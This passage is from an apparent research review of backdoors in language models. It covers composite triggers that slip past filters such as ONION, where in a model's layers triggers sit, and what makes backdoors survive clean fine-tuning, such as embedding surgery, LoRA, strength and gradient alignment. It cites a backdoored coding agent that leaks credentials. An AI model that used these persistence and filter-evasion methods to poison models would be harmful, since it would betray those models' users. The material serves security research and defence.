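An attacker can avoid perplexity filters by using common words, but a single common word would set off the backdoor by accident too often. Requiring two words makes such accidents rarer. If two unrelated words each appear in one text in 100, both appear in about one in 10,000. Zhang and colleagues designed TrojanLM around this idea, using a text generator to write a fluent sentence containing both words. Yang and colleagues also hid their three words in natural sentences, and their filter caught no more than 6.7% of these triggers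 on any of five datasets.

In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) split the trigger between two parts of a prompt. In one version, the word "instantly" goes into the instruction and "frankly" into the text to classify. Training examples containing only one of the words weren't enough to enforce this placement, because the backdoor still fired when both words were in the same part. So they added examples with the words in the wrong places, again paired with the correct answers.

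When fully triggered examples made up 3% of the training data, the attack on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model had an ASR of 100%, and incomplete or misplaced triggers activated the backdoor at most 2.1% of the time. At 1%, the ASR was 28.1% and false activations reached 16.7%, so the model needs a fair number of examples to learn that both trigger words must be present and in the right places. ONION removed none of the trigger words in the instruction and 12.1% of those in the other part of the prompt.

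Huang and colleagues assume that the victim uses the poisoned model without further training, and they didn't fine-tune it on clean data. Their high success rates are therefore evidence that two common words are hard to filter out, but not that the backdoor would survive fine-tuning.

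## Which layers hold the trigger in a poisoned model?

No single group of layers holds the trigger. A backdoor has to detect the trigger, carry a signal up through the network and turn that signal into the attacker's output, and these steps can happen at different depths. In LWP models, the lower layers still respond to the trigger after clean fine-tuning, while its effect fades in the top few. Several models poisoned without a per-layer loss also detect the trigger in early layers and produce the output in late ones, so the lower layers can hold part of a backdoor even when the attacker didn't target them.

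### Two probes of a fine-tuned LWP model

Li and colleagues ran two probes on BERT models that they had poisoned using SST-2 and then fine-tuned on clean SST-2. In the first, they predicted the label from each layer's [CLS] vector. Predictions from the lower layers were correct for ordinary reviews but gave triggered reviews the target label. When they used the top few layers, fewer triggered reviews received the target label.

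Fine-tuning had therefore left the trigger's signal in the lower layers but weakened its effect on the output. Suppose a positive review contains the trigger, and the score for "negative" is 3 points ahead at layer 9. If the last three layers add 2 points in favour of "positive", the model still labels the review negative. If fine-tuning makes them add 4, the model labels it positive, even though the vector at layer 9 is the same in both cases.

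The second probe compared pairs of texts. For each triggered text $t$, Li and colleagues made a matching text $t'$ by replacing the trigger with another meaningless string, such as "nm", that they hadn't used in poisoning. They then measured the distance between the two [CLS] vectors at a given layer:

$$d_\ell = \lVert h_\ell(t) - h_\ell(t') \rVert_2 .$$

The two texts differ only in that string, so a large distance means the layer's [CLS] vector depends on which string is present. Li and colleagues plotted four layers for three fine-tuned models. In the model that started from an ordinary BERT, the [CLS] vectors were nearly the same for both texts. They differed only in the higher layers of the model poisoned with RIPPLe, but from the first layers onwards in the LWP model.

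This is good evidence that LWP changed the lower layers as intended. It's weaker evidence about where RIPPLe plants a backdoor. RIPPLe's LFR in the main experiment was low, so fine-tuning may have mostly removed the backdoor before it was probed. Measuring the same distances before fine-tuning would have shown where the backdoor started. Also, two vectors can be far apart without either being closer to the target label, because distance doesn't measure direction.

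### Why a readable signal may not be one the model uses

A probe tests whether a layer contains information, but the model's output may not depend on that information. If BERT's upper layers detect the trigger "cf" independently, the label would still flip after the signal was deleted from layer 1's [CLS] vector.

LWP makes this problem worse because its loss already trains every layer to pass the first probe, so the only new information is that the signal is still readable after fine-tuning.

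The Gaperon models give a clear example of a signal that can be detected inside a model but doesn't affect its output. Gaperon is a family of English–French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes it switch to German. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on these models. These are small networks that rewrite a layer's vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large dictionary.

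At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in the attention output perfectly separated triggered prompts from the controls. But removing the features that Antoun and colleagues had selected there didn't reduce the switch to French, and adding one of them to ordinary prompts produced French only 1% of the time. Features of the residual stream, the running sum that each layer adds to, had much larger effects. Removing a selected set at the same layer cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them to ordinary prompts produced French 89% of the time.

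A probe can also miss a signal that the model uses. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at each layer of the same model to distinguish French from English text. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer. In layers 17 to 26 they detected almost no French in triggered English text, yet damaging the vector at the last token position in any of those layers stopped the switch to French.

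Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal is at right angles to the model's usual French direction. They also report that this direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so this geometric claim is uncertain, but the causal result doesn't depend on it.

### Swapping layers between a clean and a poisoned model

A causal test changes part of the model and observes the output. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, swapped whole layers in image classifiers:

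1. Train one model on clean data, then train a copy of it further on poisoned data.
2. Replace one layer of the poisoned copy with the clean version and measure how far the ASR falls. Do this for each layer and rank them by the fall.
3. Put the poisoned layers into the clean model one by one, in that order, until its ASR reaches a set fraction of the poisoned model's.

The second step tests whether the backdoor needs a given layer, and the third tests whether the inserted layers are enough to produce the backdoor. The layers inserted in this last step are called backdoor-critical.

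In a five-layer network, only the first fully connected layer, which comes after the convolutions, was critical. Replacing any other layer left the backdoor working, and inserting only that layer into the clean model created it. Zhuang and colleagues expect later layers to matter more because earlier ones learn simple features such as edges.

The layer's size is another possible explanation. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues, 2026) lists the layer sizes for this type of network. By those figures, the critical layer holds about 98% of the weights, so finding most of a backdoor there is weak evidence about the role of depth.

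Layers other than the critical ones can also hold a backdoor. In a test where many users trained a model together and a filter rejected suspicious updates, Zhuang and colleagues planted the backdoor either in the critical layers or in the same number of other layers. In VGG-19, it succeeded 83.9% of the time in the critical layers and 3.4% in the others. In ResNet-18, the rates were 89.9% and 46.5%, so a backdoor could still often work in layers that ordinary poisoning hardly relied on. The swap test identifies where one training run put the backdoor, but an attacker who trains the layers differently, as LWP does, may put it in different layers.

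Foroughi and colleagues used the same test and found it limited, because inserting poisoned layers into a clean model often lowers both its ordinary accuracy and the backdoor's success. Each layer has been trained to work with its neighbours, so the researchers had to train the inserted layers further to make them compatible.

This mismatch probably biases the third step against lower layers. A layer near the output can change the label by itself, but a lower layer that detects the trigger needs later layers that respond to its signal. Moving the first three layers of an LWP model into a clean BERT might not flip the label, even though those layers would still detect "cf". Swapping clean lower layers into the poisoned model would be a fairer test, but Li and colleagues tried neither swap.

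### Switching off one module at a time

Lamparth and Reuel studied the attention and feed-forward modules inside each layer. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million weights, on data in which 3% of the samples linked a three-word phrase to toxic text. They computed the loss only at the output, as usual.

They then ran the model on harmless and toxic texts without the trigger and recorded each module's average output. When they gave the model triggered texts, they replaced one module's output with its average, so the module still contributed a typical output but could no longer respond to the trigger. The ASR was 29% with nothing replaced.

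| Layer | ASR with attention averaged (%) | ASR with feed-forward module averaged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 16 |
| 3 | 26 | 13 |
| 4 | 26 | 19 |
| 5 | 29 | 30 |
| 6 | 25 | 13 |
| 7 | 23 | 25 |
| 8 | 26 | 25 |

Averaging the modules in layers 9 to 24 had no significant effect. Averaging those in layer 1 produced a zero, but that result isn't informative because it also made the text incoherent. The drops at layers 2, 3, 4 and 6 are better evidence that this backdoor depended on the first third of the network.

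But no single one of these modules held the backdoor. Averaging the feed-forward modules of layers 2 and 3 left an ASR of 12%, barely below the 13% from averaging layer 3's alone. Lamparth and Reuel also tried to build the backdoor in an unpoisoned GPT-2 by replacing those two modules with simple substitutes. The ASR reached only 3%, or 6% when they also altered the trigger's embeddings.

The original attack success rate was also low, and Lamparth and Reuel warn that stronger backdoors may work differently. In their much smaller test model, with three layers and 338,000 weights, averaging any one feed-forward module removed the backdoor completely. The results from these two models don't show that such backdoors always depend on the lower layers.

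They also tested which layers need to change during training to plant the backdoor, as distinct from which layers hold it afterwards. They froze one feed-forward module at a time while poisoning GPT-2 Medium, and the ASR fell to between 12% and 14% whether the frozen module was in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22. Freezing the module in layer 22 weakened the backdoor about as much as freezing the one in layer 2, even though averaging a module that high had made little difference once the backdoor was in place.

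A model's architecture alone doesn't determine which layers hold a backdoor. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) ablated attention heads in poisoned language models by making each head attend equally to all tokens. Disabling a single head in the critical layers lowered the attack success rate by 38 to 60 points, depending on the trigger. When the researchers planted new backdoors in a model that already had one, the critical layers moved from layer 18 to layer 4.

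### Restoring the signal piece by piece

Activation patching works in the opposite direction. It starts with a run in which the backdoor fails, and restores parts of a run in which it worked. Kulumba and colleagues used it on the 8-billion-weight Gaperon model as follows:

1. Run the model on an English text followed by the trigger, and save the output of each component.
2. Run it again with random noise in place of the trigger's embeddings, so that it continues in English.
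3. Repeat the noisy run with one saved output put back, and measure how much of the preference for French returns.

If $D$ is the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones, then

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{noise}}}{D_{\text{trigger}} - D_{\text{noise}}} \times 100\%.$$

For example, if $D$ is 4 with the trigger, −2 with noise and 1 after one component is restored, the recovery is 3/6, or 50%.

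The model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. When Kulumba and colleagues restored the vectors at all the trigger's positions, recovery was about 100% from layer 0, as expected, because those vectors are the trigger. When they restored only the last position, from which the model predicts the next token, recovery rose gradually, most steeply around layers 4 and 5. So layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger's nine tokens into that position.

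Many attention heads contribute to the effect. The strongest head restored only about 3% of it, and the top ten together restored 20–25%. The order of the three Latin words mattered little. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time, and complete reversal worked 69.8%. But scrambling the tokens within and between words stopped the heads from responding. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the early heads first assemble each word and then add the words together.

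Almost no component between layers 8 and 30 strengthened the signal, although the model needed the signal at every layer. At layer 31, the feed-forward module alone restored 62% of the preference for French. An attention module at layer 17 appeared to restore another 22%, but the error bars were wide and further tests didn't confirm its role.

The method tends to give late components higher scores, so these percentages can't be read as shares of the backdoor. The last feed-forward module acts almost directly on the output, while anything restored at layer 5 has to pass through 26 more layers that are still processing noise. The middle feed-forward modules even scored between −5% and −20%, which Kulumba and colleagues attribute to the same mismatch between restored and noisy activations rather than to real resistance to French.

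In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the real trigger for each language with ten made-up Latin phrases matched in length, which is a better comparison than noise. They tested Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights on 1,000 English passages. By patching whole layers, they found that the trigger's representation formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way up the model.

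In the largest model, this took place in the first four to seven layers, about as many as in the smaller models, so the number of layers needed doesn't seem to grow with model size. The German trigger in the smallest model was an exception, since its representation formed at an earlier token and reached the last token only around layer 12.

When Lasnier and colleagues patched individual attention heads instead, the important ones were in the upper layers. Of the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger, three to six were also among the ten that mattered most for setting the corresponding output language in ordinary text, far more than expected by chance. The late part of the backdoor thus seems to reuse components the model already had for writing French or German.

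Disabling the shared heads made German text much less likely, with or without the trigger. It had little effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because they were pretrained on so much French that other heads could replace the disabled ones.

### Do the findings conflict?

Two more experiments seem to place backdoors in the upper layers. Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, attacked a version of GPT-2 that reasons by feeding its internal vectors back into itself instead of writing out the steps. The attack trains a new embedding for the trigger, "cf", along with the rest of the weights, so the trigger enters at the bottom of the network. Yet the answers Parekh read off at each layer were nearly the same for clean and triggered inputs through the first half of the 12 layers. They diverged at layer 8 on one reasoning task and layer 10 on another.

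*Apple of Sodom* (2022) is closer to LWP because it poisons a BERT-style sentence encoder with "cf" as the trigger, though it doesn't apply a loss at each layer. [CLS] attended strongly to "cf" in the last four layers of the poisoned model, but never noticeably in a clean model. The published example is a single sentence, and attention alone doesn't show that the output depends on it, but the result agrees with Li and colleagues' probe of RIPPLe.

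Most of the apparent disagreement comes from measuring different steps:

| Study | Model | Where the effect appeared | What the test most directly locates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasnier and colleagues | Gaperon, three sizes | 7.5–25% of depth | Detecting the trigger |
| Lamparth and Reuel | GPT-2 Medium | First third | Detection and the start of the response |
| Kulumba and colleagues | Gaperon 8B | Layers 8–30 of 0–31 | Carrying the signal |
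| *Apple of Sodom* | BERT-style encoder | Last four layers | Moving the signal into [CLS] |
| Parekh | GPT-2 with 12 layers | From layer 8 or 10 | Changing the answer |
| Kulumba and colleagues | Gaperon 8B | Layer 31 | Producing the output |

Antoun and colleagues' results show that which layers appear to hold the trigger depends heavily on where one measures. They could control the switch to French at layer 15, in the middle of the network, because the signal passes through it. After layer 31, the features they found only reflected the choice of language, and removing them did not lower the French rate, which was 71% before and 77% after. This is consistent with the large role of layer 31's feed-forward module, because they measured the vector after that module had turned the signal into French.

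Lamparth and Reuel found that early feed-forward modules mattered most, while in Gaperon attention heads gathered the trigger. Single heads had large effects in *Backdoor Collapse* but not in Gaperon or in Parekh's model, where the strongest head accounted for 3 points of ASR. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) also found an effect spread across layers, for backdoors that appear only when a user compresses the weights to fewer bits. The triggers, models and tests all differ, so it isn't clear which of them explains the different results.

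The difference between BERT and Gaperon matters most for LWP, and the length of the trigger may explain it. Gaperon has to combine nine tokens to recognise its trigger phrase. The embedding of a single-token trigger such as "cf" already identifies it, so in BERT the signal need not reach the [CLS] vector until a late layer. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues' second probe found the largest distances at the trigger's own position. On this reading, LWP makes the signal enter the [CLS] vector earlier, but the lower layers could already detect a single-word trigger without it.

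No one has yet tested whether that early entry matters to the fine-tuned model, though the matched texts with "cf" and "nm" would make the test simple. A researcher could run the LWP model on a triggered review and replace the [CLS] vector at layer 3 with the one from the matching "nm" text. If the label no longer flipped, the output would depend on the signal LWP planted in the lower layers. If it still flipped, the upper layers would be detecting "cf" without that signal, and LWP's better survival would need another explanation, such as a stronger backdoor throughout the network.

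## Does a backdoor nearer the input survive longer?

A backdoor usually survives fine-tuning when the user's training barely changes the weights it depends on. Placing the backdoor near the input can help by keeping those changes small, but there is little evidence that it helps in any other way. The closest experiments vary where the trigger enters the model or which weights the user updates, and none compares backdoors at different depths of BERT with everything else held equal. In some of these experiments, other factors had effects on survival at least as large as the advantage Li, Song and colleagues attributed to depth.

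### The trigger word's embedding

The lowest possible position for a backdoor is the trigger word's embedding, which clean fine-tuning hardly changes if the word is rare. For a token $w$, the gradient of the user's loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{FT}}{\partial E_w} = \sum_{i:\,x_i = w} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{FT}}{\partial e_i},$$

where $E_w$ is the token's row in the embedding table and $e_i$ is the vector that BERT looks up at position $i$. The sum covers only the positions where $w$ occurs. If "cf" never occurs in the user's data, the gradient is zero at every step. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly as training goes on, can still change the row. But with a decay strength of 0.01 and a learning rate of 2e-5, 6,300 steps shrink it by only about 0.13%.

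Kurita and colleagues exploited this with embedding surgery, the extra step in RIPPLES:

1. Train a simple classifier on word counts and pick the ten words that it most strongly associates with the target label. For positive sentiment, these would be words like "great" and "amazing".
2. Fine-tune a separate, clean BERT and average its embeddings for those ten words.
3. Give every trigger word this average as its new embedding, then run RIPPLe from there.

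They also tested surgery without RIPPLe and surgery after RIPPLe instead of before it. The table gives the LFR on SST-2 after the harsher fine-tuning (learning rate 5e-5, batch size 8), where an unpoisoned model scored 6.3%.

| Attacker's data | BadNet (%) | Surgery alone | Surgery, then BadNet | RIPPLe | RIPPLe, then surgery | Surgery, then RIPPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 39.5 | 38.6 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 34.9 | 63.1 |
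| IMDb | 10.3 | 30.1 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Yelp | 25.5 | 32.0 | 37.6 | 14.3 | 38.0 | 50.0 |
| Amazon | 14.7 | 32.7 | 57.2 | 10.3 | 35.3 | 55.8 |

The best evidence for placing a backdoor near the input comes from using embedding surgery alone. This changes five embeddings, or 3,840 of BERT's 110 million weights, and involves no training on triggered texts. It still beat BadNet with all three proxy datasets and nearly matched it with SST-2.

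But a backdoor can fail even when its trigger's embedding is stable, because the layers above can stop mapping that embedding to the target label. This often happened with BadNet's rare trigger words. Surgery before RIPPLe also gave an LFR 12 to 28 points higher than surgery after it, although both orders change the same embeddings.

Surgery probably works partly because it gives the trigger a meaning that is useful for the user's task. Training on film reviews teaches the upper layers to respond to words like "great", so they also respond to a trigger with a similar embedding. Surgery therefore puts the backdoor at the bottom of the network and makes it more compatible with clean fine-tuning, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

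The results for Embedding Poisoning (EP), which changes only the trigger's embedding, are also mixed. In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, EP had a higher ASR than LWP on three of the four dataset pairs, but a much lower ASR when SST-2 was the proxy for IMDB.

### Freezing layers in image models

In image recognition, the user's choice of which layers to freeze can decide whether a backdoor survives at all. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, planted what they called latent backdoors in networks meant for reuse, including a 16-layer face-recognition model. The attacker picks a person whom the model doesn't yet recognise but whom a future user might add. The attacker then trains the model so that any photo with a small square in one corner gives nearly the same output at layer $k$ as a photo of that person. The loss for a photo $x$ with correct label $y$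 is

$$\ell\left(y, F(x)\right) + \lambda\, D\!\left(F^{k}(\hat{x}),\, \phi\right),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the photo with the square added, $F^k$ is the output of layer $k$, $\phi$ is the typical output there for the target person, and $D$ is the mean squared difference.

If the user freezes layers 1 to $k$, the backdoor should survive any changes to the layers above. A triggered photo and a real photo of the target still give nearly the same output at layer $k$, so the upper layers will almost always give them the same label. If the finished model recognises the target, it will also misidentify anyone whose photo contains the square. LWP doesn't guarantee this, because its triggered texts don't have to match ordinary negative reviews exactly at a lower layer.

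Experiments support this argument. Yao and colleagues planted the trigger at layer 14 and got an ASR of 100% when the user froze the first 14 or 15 layers. When the user's training changed any layer before the 14th, the ASR dropped to 0%. With the first 15 layers frozen, a trigger planted at layer 15 also reached 100%, so planting it one layer lower made no difference.

This supports putting a backdoor in layers that the user won't change, but not putting it as low as possible. Planting the trigger below layer 14 made the attack much less successful in the first place. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the size of the early layers' outputs, which can contain around 25,000 numbers and make the optimisation hard to solve. BERT's [CLS] vector has 768 numbers at every layer, so this obstacle may not apply to BERT.

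The all-or-nothing result probably doesn't apply to BERT either, since even BadNet backdoors in BERT often survive training of the whole model. But Lee, Tang and Lin found that BERT users can freeze the lower layers with little loss of performance on sentiment tasks, and doing so would leave the lower-layer part of an LWP backdoor unchanged.

### A backdoor near the output can survive too

In *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) made backdoors close to the output survive well. Their method, Venom, adds a second loss to an existing attack on image classifiers. This loss makes triggered images activate neurons that the model needs for ordinary images of the target class, so clean training tends to preserve the neurons the backdoor uses.

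Eight attacks on a VGG-19 network had an average attack success rate of 31.8% after fine-tuning on clean images. Adding Venom, which used ten neurons in the last convolutional layer, raised the average to 77.2%. For BadNets, the rate rose from 5.9% to 71.8%.

Zhao and colleagues compared the last four of the network's 16 convolutional layers and found that survival mostly improved towards the output. This goes against a simple rule that lower is better, but they didn't test the earlier layers, because these contained no neurons specific to the target class. Their score also combines ASR with clean accuracy and averages over eight defences, only one of which is plain fine-tuning.

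The choice of neurons mattered even within one layer, since replacing the selected neurons with random ones from the same layer lowered the score by about 11 points. Spreading the loss over two to four layers also lowered the score, by 8 to 11 points, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to conflicting gradients from the different layers. LWP's loss is spread over 12 layers and has a different purpose, but the result is a reason to test whether a loss at a single low layer would do better.

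### What happens when the pretrained weights stay fixed?

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) is the clearest test of whether changes to the pretrained weights erase backdoors, because it keeps all those weights fixed and trains a small set of new ones. LoRA, one common method, replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$ and trains only the thin matrices $A$ and $B$. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 8, the user trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. P-tuning v1 instead learns a few extra vectors that go into the model alongside the text. P-tuning v2 trains more parameters than v1.

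*Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* compares parameter-efficient fine-tuning with full fine-tuning. The attacker planted backdoors by training the whole model on IMDb, with no per-layer loss, and the user then fine-tuned it on clean SST-2. The triggers were a rare word, a fixed sentence, or a particular sentence structure.

| Model | Trigger | ASR after full fine-tuning (%) | LoRA | P-tuning v1 | P-tuning v2 |
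|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Rare word (BadNet) | 77.6 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 |
| BERT | Fixed sentence | 68.2 | 100 | 99.3 | 95.9 |
| BERT | Sentence structure | 67.9 | 79.3 | 88.0 | 80.8 |
| RoBERTa | Rare word (BadNet) | 13.8 | 99.7 | 99.9+ | 43.8 |
| RoBERTa | Fixed sentence | 9.4 | 87.1 | 98.6 | 66.3 |
| RoBERTa | Sentence structure | 58.5 | 71.1 | 72.7 | 66.4 |
| LLaMA | Rare word (BadNet) | 33.7 | 100 | 100 | – |
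| LLaMA | Fixed sentence | 14.2 | 100 | 100 | – |
| LLaMA | Sentence structure | 47.2 | 70.9 | 87.0 | – |

Every backdoor survived LoRA better than full fine-tuning, often by a wide margin. A plain BadNet backdoor in BERT kept 99.7% after LoRA, so LWP could add almost nothing. An attacker who expects users to choose LoRA therefore has little reason to target the lower layers.

The result supports Li, Song and colleagues' claim that changes to the pretrained weights are what usually erase a backdoor. It provides no evidence for their claim that a backdoor is safest in the lower layers, because LoRA also leaves the upper layers' original weights fixed. Applying LoRA only to the lower layers, or only to the upper ones, would have been more informative.

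Fixed weights don't guarantee survival either. In RoBERTa, the rare-word backdoor kept nearly 100% after P-tuning v1 but only 43.8% after P-tuning v2. The paper attributes the gap to v2 having more trainable parameters. Those parameters can change how the model processes a triggered text even though the weights containing the backdoor don't change.

The attacker's data also had a large effect. For the sentence trigger in LLaMA, the ASR after full fine-tuning was 14.2% when the attacker used IMDb and 99.7% when the attacker used SST-2 itself. For the rare-word trigger in BERT, the ASR was instead higher with IMDb (77.6%) than with SST-2 (45.8%). Within each comparison, the attacker trained the same model in the same way, with the loss at the output, so differences this large can arise without any deliberate change in the backdoor's position.

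### What else could explain survival?

**How far the weights move.** Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, proved a bound for an idealised model whose loss is strongly convex, meaning that it's shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. With a suitable learning rate, clean training gets within a distance $\epsilon$ of the clean solution in

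$$\frac{\alpha\,\gamma_p}{\epsilon\left(\alpha\,\sigma_p + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma_b\right)}$$

steps. Here $\alpha$ is the share of poisoned examples in the attacker's training data, $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_b$ are the minimum curvatures of the poisoning loss and the clean loss, and $\gamma_p$ is the maximum curvature of the poisoning loss. If the two minimum curvatures are equal, the number of steps is proportional to $\alpha$, so poisoning half the data instead of a tenth allows the backdoor to last five times as long.

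The bound does not take layers into account. It also assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, which rules out any backdoor that survives clean training. Real networks have many good solutions, and some contain backdoors. Still, in experiments on image classifiers, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues found that three kinds of backdoor faded over repeated rounds of clean updates.

The size of the update is somewhat related to depth. If backdoors in the lower layers survive longer only because fine-tuning changes those layers less, they should lose that advantage when fine-tuning changes every layer by the same amount.

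**Backdoor strength at release.** Two backdoors with an ASR of 100% can still differ greatly in how confidently the model produces the attacker's output. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied this in software-engineering agents in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the attacker's output was a command that leaks login credentials. After 3,000 updates on clean data, the ASR fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then left these figures almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%.

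They defined strength as

$$S = -\log(\mathcal{L}_P + \epsilon),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_P$ is the poisoning loss at release and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. A rise in $S$ from 10.9 to 14.3 means that the loss falls from about 0.00002 to 0.0000006. The model produces the attacker's output almost every time in either case, so ASR at release can hardly detect the difference. Yet when Zhan and colleagues varied strength in the 7-billion-weight model and kept the gradients' compatibility nearly constant, the ASR after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to 95% for the strongest.

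LWP's 12 triggered losses per text may simply plant a stronger backdoor, which is the most serious rival explanation for its results. LWP's lead over BadNet on SST-2 was smaller than the gap between the weakest and strongest backdoors in the agent study, though the models and tasks are too different to compare the sizes directly. Li, Song and colleagues can't rule this explanation out because they don't report the poisoning loss at release.

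The P-Trojan attack is based on the inner-product argument. Cui and colleagues chose its trigger tokens to align the clean and poisoning gradients. They compared it with BadNet, with BadNet-CE, which chooses the tokens that give the lowest poisoning loss, and with BadEdit, which directly edits the feed-forward weights of chosen layers. The table gives the ASR before and after fine-tuning on clean SST-2.

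| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B: release (%) | After clean training | Llama 3.2 1B: release | After clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 46 | 0 | 87 | 4 |
| BadNet-CE | 100 | 4 | 100 | 77 |
| BadEdit | 53 | 54 | 49 | 53 |
| P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The most useful comparison is between BadNet-CE and P-Trojan. Both choose their trigger tokens by optimisation, both start at 100% ASR, and neither targets particular layers. In the Qwen model, BadNet-CE almost disappeared while P-Trojan survived completely. The two might still differ in strength at release, since the paper reports only ASR. The gap was smaller in the Llama model, so the benefit of alignment varies.

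A second test fits the same explanation. After cleaning the Qwen model on SST-2, Cui and colleagues trained it further on mathematics and programming. P-Trojan's ASR fell to 67%, but mixing in clean examples from SST-2, the backdoor's own task, kept it at 100%. Freezing part of the model also kept the ASR at 100%, though it cut the programming score to 9.8%, compared with about 46% for the other two approaches.

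Zhan and colleagues measured compatibility differently, as the component of the clean gradient $g$ that lies along the poisoning gradient $p$:

$$C = \frac{p^{\top} g}{\lVert p \rVert}.$$

Among backdoors of similar strength, those with higher $C$ generally survived better, although not at every step. PersistBD, an attack from the same paper, trains for strength and compatibility together. In the 7-billion-weight model, it raised $C$ from −0.079 to +0.016 and the ASR after fine-tuning from 20% to 74%. The ASR rose from 8% to 21% in the 3-billion-weight model and from 7% to 37% in the 30-billion-weight model. According to the paper, its comparisons separate the two factors only approximately, and gradients at release can't predict thousands of later updates.

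**How flat the loss is.** A backdoor should tolerate larger weight changes if the poisoning loss rises slowly in every direction. Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, trained image classifiers to have this property. Their first stage uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which reduces the worst loss within a small distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

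$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \rho} \mathcal{L}(\theta + \delta).$$

The second stage simulates the user's fine-tuning. It continues training on clean data at a tenth of the first stage's learning rate, with an optional penalty for forgetting the first stage.

To see what fine-tuning did, Pham and colleagues interpolated linearly from the released weights to the fine-tuned ones, measuring loss, clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) at points between them. For an ordinary backdoor, clean accuracy stayed level while the poisoning loss rose and the ASR fell almost to zero. For their backdoor, the poisoning loss stayed low and the ASR high along the whole line.

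Flatness may not fully explain why the backdoor survived. The gradients on clean data also stayed small while the user fine-tuned the model, presumably because the second stage had already trained it on similar data. Plain gradient descent usually moves the weights less when gradients are small, so the backdoor may have survived for that reason, whatever the shape of the loss.

How the attacker plants the backdoor seems to affect whether it survives. BadEdit directly edits a few layers and trains nothing else, and its ASR didn't fall at all in the table above. BadNet started from a similar ASR in the Qwen model and ended at 0%. In a smaller Qwen model, however, BadEdit's ASR fell from 69% to 48%. Position could also explain part of the difference between the two methods, because BadEdit restricts the backdoor to particular layers and Cui and colleagues didn't vary which layers it edited.

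### The missing experiment

LWP could change strength, gradient compatibility and flatness together. For instance, its shared classification head may reduce conflict with the user's task, and separate trigger detectors in several layers could help the backdoor tolerate damage to any one of them. Nobody has published measurements of these three properties for LWP, so we can't tell whether depth has any further effect when all three are equal.

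A fairly small experiment could find out:

1. Start with two copies of a BERT model already fine-tuned for sentiment. Poison one by training only layers 1 to 6 and the other by training only layers 7 to 12, with the embeddings and the head fixed and the loss at the output in both cases.
2. Stop each copy at the same poisoning loss, because equal ASRs can hide large differences in strength.
3. Measure gradient compatibility on the user's data, and measure flatness by adding random changes of a fixed size to the weights. Keep only pairs of models that match closely on both.
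4. Fine-tune both copies on the same clean data, first in the usual way and then with each layer's update scaled so that every layer moves equally far.

The two kinds of fine-tuning would distinguish three possibilities:

| Fine-tuning | If depth has no effect | If lower layers help only by moving less | If lower layers help for another reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | No difference | Lower-layer backdoor survives better | Lower-layer backdoor survives better |
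| Equal movement in every layer | No difference | No difference | Lower-layer backdoor survives better |

A further run that updates only layers 7 to 12 would test whether changes in the upper half can disable a backdoor even when its lower-half weights stay fixed. With five random seeds, two backdoors and three kinds of fine-tuning, the experiment needs only 30 fine-tuning runs.

Researchers could test LWP the same way, by training a BadNet backdoor until its poisoning loss at the last layer matched LWP's and then fine-tuning both. If LWP's lead over BadNet on SST-2 disappeared, the extra strength of LWP's backdoor would be enough to explain the original result.

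## Which defences work against a backdoor in the lower layers?

The defences with the best published results against LWP change weights throughout the network. *Fine-mixing*, which restores most of the weights to trusted values, cut LWP's ASR on SST-2 from 100% to 15.8%. PURE, which can remove attention heads from any layer, cut LWP's LFR to about 15% when the attacker had only proxy data, but left it at 71% when the attacker had the user's own dataset. Other defences concentrate on the upper layers, where their designers expected backdoors to be. LWP should defeat these defences, but that claim rests mostly on argument rather than experiment.

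### Defences aimed at the upper layers

A simple defence is to replace the top layers' weights with random numbers before fine-tuning, which erases anything the attacker stored there. The user then has to train those layers from scratch on labelled clean data, and probably needs a lot of it, because the replacement also erases what the layers learned in pretraining.

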